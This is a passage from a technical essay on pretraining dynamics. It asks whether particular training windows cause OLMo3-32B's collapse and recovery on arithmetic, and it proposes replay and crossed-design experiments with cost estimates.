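Relevant text may be concentrated in fewer documents than the table assumes. OLMo3's academic PDFs average about 9,600 tokens, compared with 1,430 for web pages, and one long document could contain thousands of worked sums. If the amount of relevant text per document has a standard deviation of c times its mean, the variation grows by a factor of √(1 + c²). With c = 3, the variation rises from 0.9% to 2.8% for the common type and from 28% to 89% for the rarest.

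The objection therefore does not refute the hypothesis, but something must amplify small differences between windows for the hypothesis to hold. At the sharpest threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments, a 10% change in frequency made the difference between substantial learning and almost none. Natural windows vary by that much only for types that make up less than about one document in 100,000.

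Competition might provide the amplification, because any gain by one circuit weakens the other. But the same feedback should make the winner hard to dislodge, as it did in Singh and colleagues' network. Strong feedback would therefore explain the abrupt collapse but not the quick recovery. For Wen and colleagues' hypothesis to hold, the feedback must magnify a small surplus and still let the next window reverse the result.

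### Is this an alternative to optimization?

Wen and colleagues present capacity allocation as an alternative to standard optimization dynamics, but random differences between windows are themselves gradient noise summed over thousands of steps.

Suppose documents of type k make up a fraction pₖ of the data and each shifts the margin by eₖ. Over a window of N documents, the random part of the total shift has a variance of about

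N · Σ pₖeₖ².

One could describe the same shift as a surplus of certain documents or as gradient noise that happened to build up in one direction. For a typical shift of 5 nats over 13 million documents, the root-mean-square effect per document is only 0.0014 nats. No single type of document has to be responsible, because many weak, unrelated effects can add up to the same variance. A single update can have almost no effect even when the accumulated noise is large, as the calculations for the one-step test showed.

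Competition for capacity is therefore a distinct alternative to fast oscillation at the edge of stability, but not to slow wandering. Sampling could perturb the model while competition between circuits determines how strongly the margin responds, so both explanations could be partly right.

The capacity hypothesis further predicts that identifiable kinds of text push the model in the same direction whenever they occur. It also predicts that the general circuit weakens as the shallow one grows, whereas independent wandering would not link the two. Researchers could test the first prediction by training from the same checkpoint on different text.

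### Replaying a training window

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) provide a template in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training from checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model, using the restored optimizer state and the original training data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with passages about invented people and events, and they measured the model's predictions after every step.

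The probability the model assigned to each new fact jumped within a few training steps, then declined unless the passage appeared again. The gain was largest for the exact wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. Recent text therefore has a temporary influence, as the capacity hypothesis requires. But that influence was strongest on the text's own wording, which makes it less likely that a few documents could change how a model handles hundreds of different sums.

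Researchers could extend the earlier two-copy test, which trains OLMo3-32B from 2.17T to 2.19T tokens on new text, in the same way:

| Training text | Adam averages | What another collapse would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original batches in the original order | Original | The replay reproduces the run |
| Original documents in a new order | Original | The exact order is not essential |
| New random documents | Original | The particular documents are not essential |
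| Original batches in the original order | From a neighbouring checkpoint | The exact optimizer state is not essential |

Researchers would need to run the exact replay first to confirm that they have the right batches, because Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mix as a reconstruction of the data sampled during training. If a faithful replay did not collapse, the published checkpoint at 2.19T might be defective, or tiny numerical differences might be enough to change the outcome.

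If the original documents led to a collapse in any order and new documents usually did not, the content of the window would be the likely cause. If 20% of random windows caused a collapse and the original documents had no special effect, the chance that all five reshuffled runs would collapse is only 0.03%. The 12 runs (one exact replay, five reshuffled, five with new documents and one with different Adam averages) would cost about $84,000 at the earlier estimate of $7,000 each.

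If only the original order produced a collapse, the cause could be the text near the end of the window, which the model has had less time to forget. Reversing the order of the batches would test this. Training could also amplify small differences between orders, in which case the window would have no consistent effect. The Adam averages retain gradients for only tens of steps, so they could influence a result 2,384 steps later only through such amplification.

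The effect of a window may also depend on the model that receives it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small transformers on geometric relations between cities, varying only the initial weights and the data order. After fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on combinations of cities from different regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pre-training losses differed by at most 5%. They then recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order would do in other pairings.

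Other experiments also find that data order matters, though over whole runs rather than single windows. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that data order and initial weights had similar effects on model behavior on unfamiliar data, but did not affect accuracy on familiar data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that Pythia models went through the same training phases with random and sorted data, but that stability differed more between the orders in smaller models. This would be expected if order matters more when capacity is tight.

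A crossed design would allow for such interactions in OLMo3-32B. Researchers could take four checkpoints and four windows from the original run, train each checkpoint on each window, and record the change in the margin:

Δm = average + checkpoint effect + window effect + interaction + remaining noise.

Repeating every combination with the documents in a different order would separate the interaction from the noise. The 32 runs would cost about $224,000. A large window effect would support Wen and colleagues' hypothesis, because it would mean that the same text pushes different checkpoints in the same direction. If the interaction dominated, whether a window favoured the shallow or the general answer would depend on the checkpoint, and selecting data in advance would be much harder.

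If a window did have a consistent effect, researchers could next search for the responsible text by replacing half of the window's documents with random ones, checking whether the collapse still occurs, and repeating this on the half that causes it. A few rounds would isolate the cause if it were one kind of document, such as numbered lists. If the effect came from millions of weak contributions, it would shrink gradually with each replacement, as expected from accumulated gradient noise.
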